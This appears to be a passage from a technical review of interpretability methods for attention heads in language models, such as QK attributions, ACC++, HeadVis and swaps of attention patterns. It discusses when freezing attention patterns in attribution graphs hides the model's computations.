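A second case shows more clearly what the OV circuits alone can't reveal. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the answer traces back to fairly similar features on the word "banana", but different heads carry them. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they don't. When Kamath and colleagues changed "yellow" to "red" only in the queries of these heads, the model's answer switched from "Yes" to "No". The same heads help to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The comparison happens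 in the QK circuits, so a frozen attention pattern records only its result.

QK attributions have limits too. They explain an attention score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, and the researchers have to look by hand for the competing tokens that matter. In models with RoPE, the score also depends on rotations that aren't in the residual stream. The researchers have published results for a handful of prompts, which they call first attempts.

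Freezing attention may also make individual heads look more important than they are. In the same experiments, the researchers had to alter between 3% and 10% of all heads to change the model's behaviour on one prompt. When they froze the patterns of the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, later heads normally start attending to it instead, which freezing prevents.

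Sparse attention leaves fewer scores to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) found that when the sparse version of GPT-2 outputs the opposite of "large", the keys that matter depend mainly on features for "opposite" and "large".

A more radical fix replaces the attention layer with many simple units that have their own queries and keys. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) used such units to recover an induction circuit in a two-layer transformer, a model too weak to show much else. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers attribution graphs of Qwen3-1.7B that include such units as nodes.

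### Removing causes until attention drops

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace the causes of attention without training any replacement for the model's parts. Their method, ACC++, improves on one from *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* and needs only a single run of the model. It starts with a head that attends strongly from one position to another, and writes the head's QK circuit as a sum of simple channels:

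$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}.$$

Each channel compares one direction $u_k$ on the query side with one direction $v_k$ on the key side, and $\sigma_k$ is its strength. Each earlier component's output along each direction is a candidate cause, which the researchers call a signal. ACC++ estimates how much each signal contributes to the attention weight, removes the largest contributor, and recalculates the softmax. It continues until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the explanation, and the method repeats the procedure on the heads that produced them.

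In the simplified multiple-choice example, removing the signal worth 3 points lowers the weight on B from 0.99 to 0.79, and also removing the one worth 2 points lowers it to 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, both signals belong to the explanation. A signal that added 4 points to all three options would come first in a list sorted by size, but ACC++ would leave it out because removing it doesn't change the weights. ACC++ therefore accounts for the competition between tokens that QK attributions miss.

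Franco and colleagues applied the method to sentences in which the model must choose between two names. In GPT-2 Small, the average circuit had 154 connections, compared with 639 under the earlier method. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", head 9 of the tenth layer attends to "Kelly" because four earlier heads have marked that name as the second item in a pair. When the right name comes first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the same head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. With attention frozen, the two explanations would look alike, since the head copies a name in both cases.

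A language model wrote these descriptions, and another test checked whether each one fitted its signal's strongest examples better than random ones. The pass rate was 63% in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to send a signal, which could be the most important part when a question depends on recalling a date.

### The same head on other texts

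QK attributions and ACC++ explain one prompt at a time, and a head may behave differently on other texts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool that shows where a head attends most strongly across a large collection of texts, together with its QK attributions.

When Luger and colleagues looked up the head that selects multiple-choice answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, none of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. The head also helped with sentiment classification and with dialogue between two speakers. In each case, it seemed to find content that the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat. "Finds the correct answer" was a fair description on the original prompt but far too narrow in general. The researchers lean towards thinking the head has a single function, but they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

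Another head, which earlier work studied for its role in measuring the width of a line of text, also joins pieces of long words and of years. The model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. QK attributions for individual years showed the expected match between the two pieces. The researchers had to try every year to discover that the head attends strongly for the years 1000 through 1986 but not for later years.

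A third head attends to things that don't belong together. The researchers wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. But in ordinary text, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had written information about Zambia at that "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the weight to 0.08. An analyst who froze the pattern would see the 0.87 but not that it came from comparing two countries.

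HeadVis examines one pair of positions at a time, so it would miss a head like the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, which attends to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind otherwise.

### Swapping attention patterns between runs

Moving attention patterns from one run to another is a more direct way to measure what they contribute. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) did this with looped transformers, which pass the text through the same layers repeatedly, in this case a two-layer block run six times. The models received a graph in which every node points to one other node, and had to name the node eight steps from a given start.

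The researchers then froze the models' weights and trained two small linear maps that each adjust the residual stream before one extra loop. One map makes the model move one step further along the graph, and the other makes it move two. In one model, the maps succeeded 99.6% and 98.2% of the time, respectively, on new graphs. The maps treat each position separately, so they can't look anything up in the graph themselves.

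Wu and colleagues took two runs on the same input and swapped their second-layer attention patterns, while each run kept its own values. The patterns from the two-step run raised the share of two-step answers in the one-step run from 0.1% to 65.9%. In the other direction, one-step answers rose from 0.5% to 78.5%. The attention patterns therefore carried much of the decision about how far to move, and an analyst who froze them would take that decision as given. The figures are averages over three models that the researchers chose because they had already shown both step lengths, so the result shows that routing can carry a decision, but not how often it does so in ordinary models.

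A related experiment distinguished the position a head reads from the content at that position. Suppose the first run moves from node C to node D, but C leads to E in the second run's graph. When the researchers gave the second run one head's attention pattern from the first, the second run produced E in 77.8% of cases, because the head now read the entry for C, which contained the second graph's content. When they transferred the head's whole output instead, the second run produced D in 80.9% of cases.

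*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) provides similar evidence from ordinary language models. It swapped the attention patterns of a band of middle layers between two training checkpoints that responded differently to cues in a question. The swap transferred 61% to 73% of that difference in two model families, Tulu and OLMo. The tests used fewer than 60 questions per family. In Tulu, some control swaps that included one later layer worked equally well, so the effect isn't specific to the middle layers.

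*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) comes closest to measuring what is lost when attention is frozen. The experimenters changed the output of earlier attention layers while holding the attention patterns of a few later heads at their original values. Holding those patterns fixed removed a substantial part of the change's effect on the model's answer. An attribution graph with frozen attention would miss that part.

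### Where freezing would be safe

The equation for the change in a head's output suggests that the loss from freezing depends on how the head forms its pattern. Freezing loses little for a head whose pattern is the same on every input, because the part it omits is close to zero. It loses a lot for a symbolic head, whose pattern is the result of a search. The loss is intermediate for heads that choose a position according to the current token, because freezing hides the effect of the query but there is no match with the source to hide.

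Before drawing a graph, an analyst could run a replacement test, giving each head its mean attention pattern and checking whether the output under study changes. Heads whose replacement leaves the output unchanged could stay frozen without further explanation. The others would need QK attributions or ACC++, which take enough work that a shorter list of heads would help.

No one seems to have used a replacement test for this purpose. Li and colleagues used theirs to make training more efficient. *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers* (Thornton, 2026) sorted heads into positional and content classes to compress models. Only 7 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small were classed as positional, meaning that their average patterns depended mostly on distance. Giving all seven a fixed pattern that depends only on distance raised perplexity by 2.5%. Giving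 it to six, without the most doubtful head, raised perplexity by 0.3%.

Thornton's control experiment shows why anyone who adopts the rule shouldn't rely on average perplexity, which can't detect a head that matters on only a few tokens. Perplexity fell by 0.2% when seven of the heads that looked least positional received their own average patterns, so by that measure alone they would be safe to freeze. The test should instead use the output that the graph is supposed to explain, on prompts where the head is active.

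The shape of an attention pattern also doesn't reliably show whether the pattern depends on content. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and this prediction depends on heads that attend from the first "Sally" to the "Aunt" just before it. These look like previous-token heads, but when Kamath and colleagues decomposed their attention scores, most of the total came from first-name features on the query side and features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." on the key side. The analysis left out position, which may also matter. Replacing these heads' patterns with a fixed one would show whether content makes a difference.

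An analyst also cannot rely on small changes to the input to show whether the attention pattern is fixed. If a head puts 99% of its attention on one token, lowering that token's score by 1 still leaves it with 97%, so the pattern seems almost constant. Lowering the score by 10 leaves it with less than 1%.

The test prompts therefore have to differ in whatever the head might be responding to. For the question about World War II, the prompts should also ask about other events, and the right answer should appear equally often in each position. The mean pattern of the head that selects the answer then gives each option about a third of the attention, and replacing the head's own pattern with this mean destroys the model's ability to choose. If B were right in every prompt, the mean pattern would put 99% on B, the replacement would do no harm, and the analyst would freeze the one head whose attention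 needed explaining.
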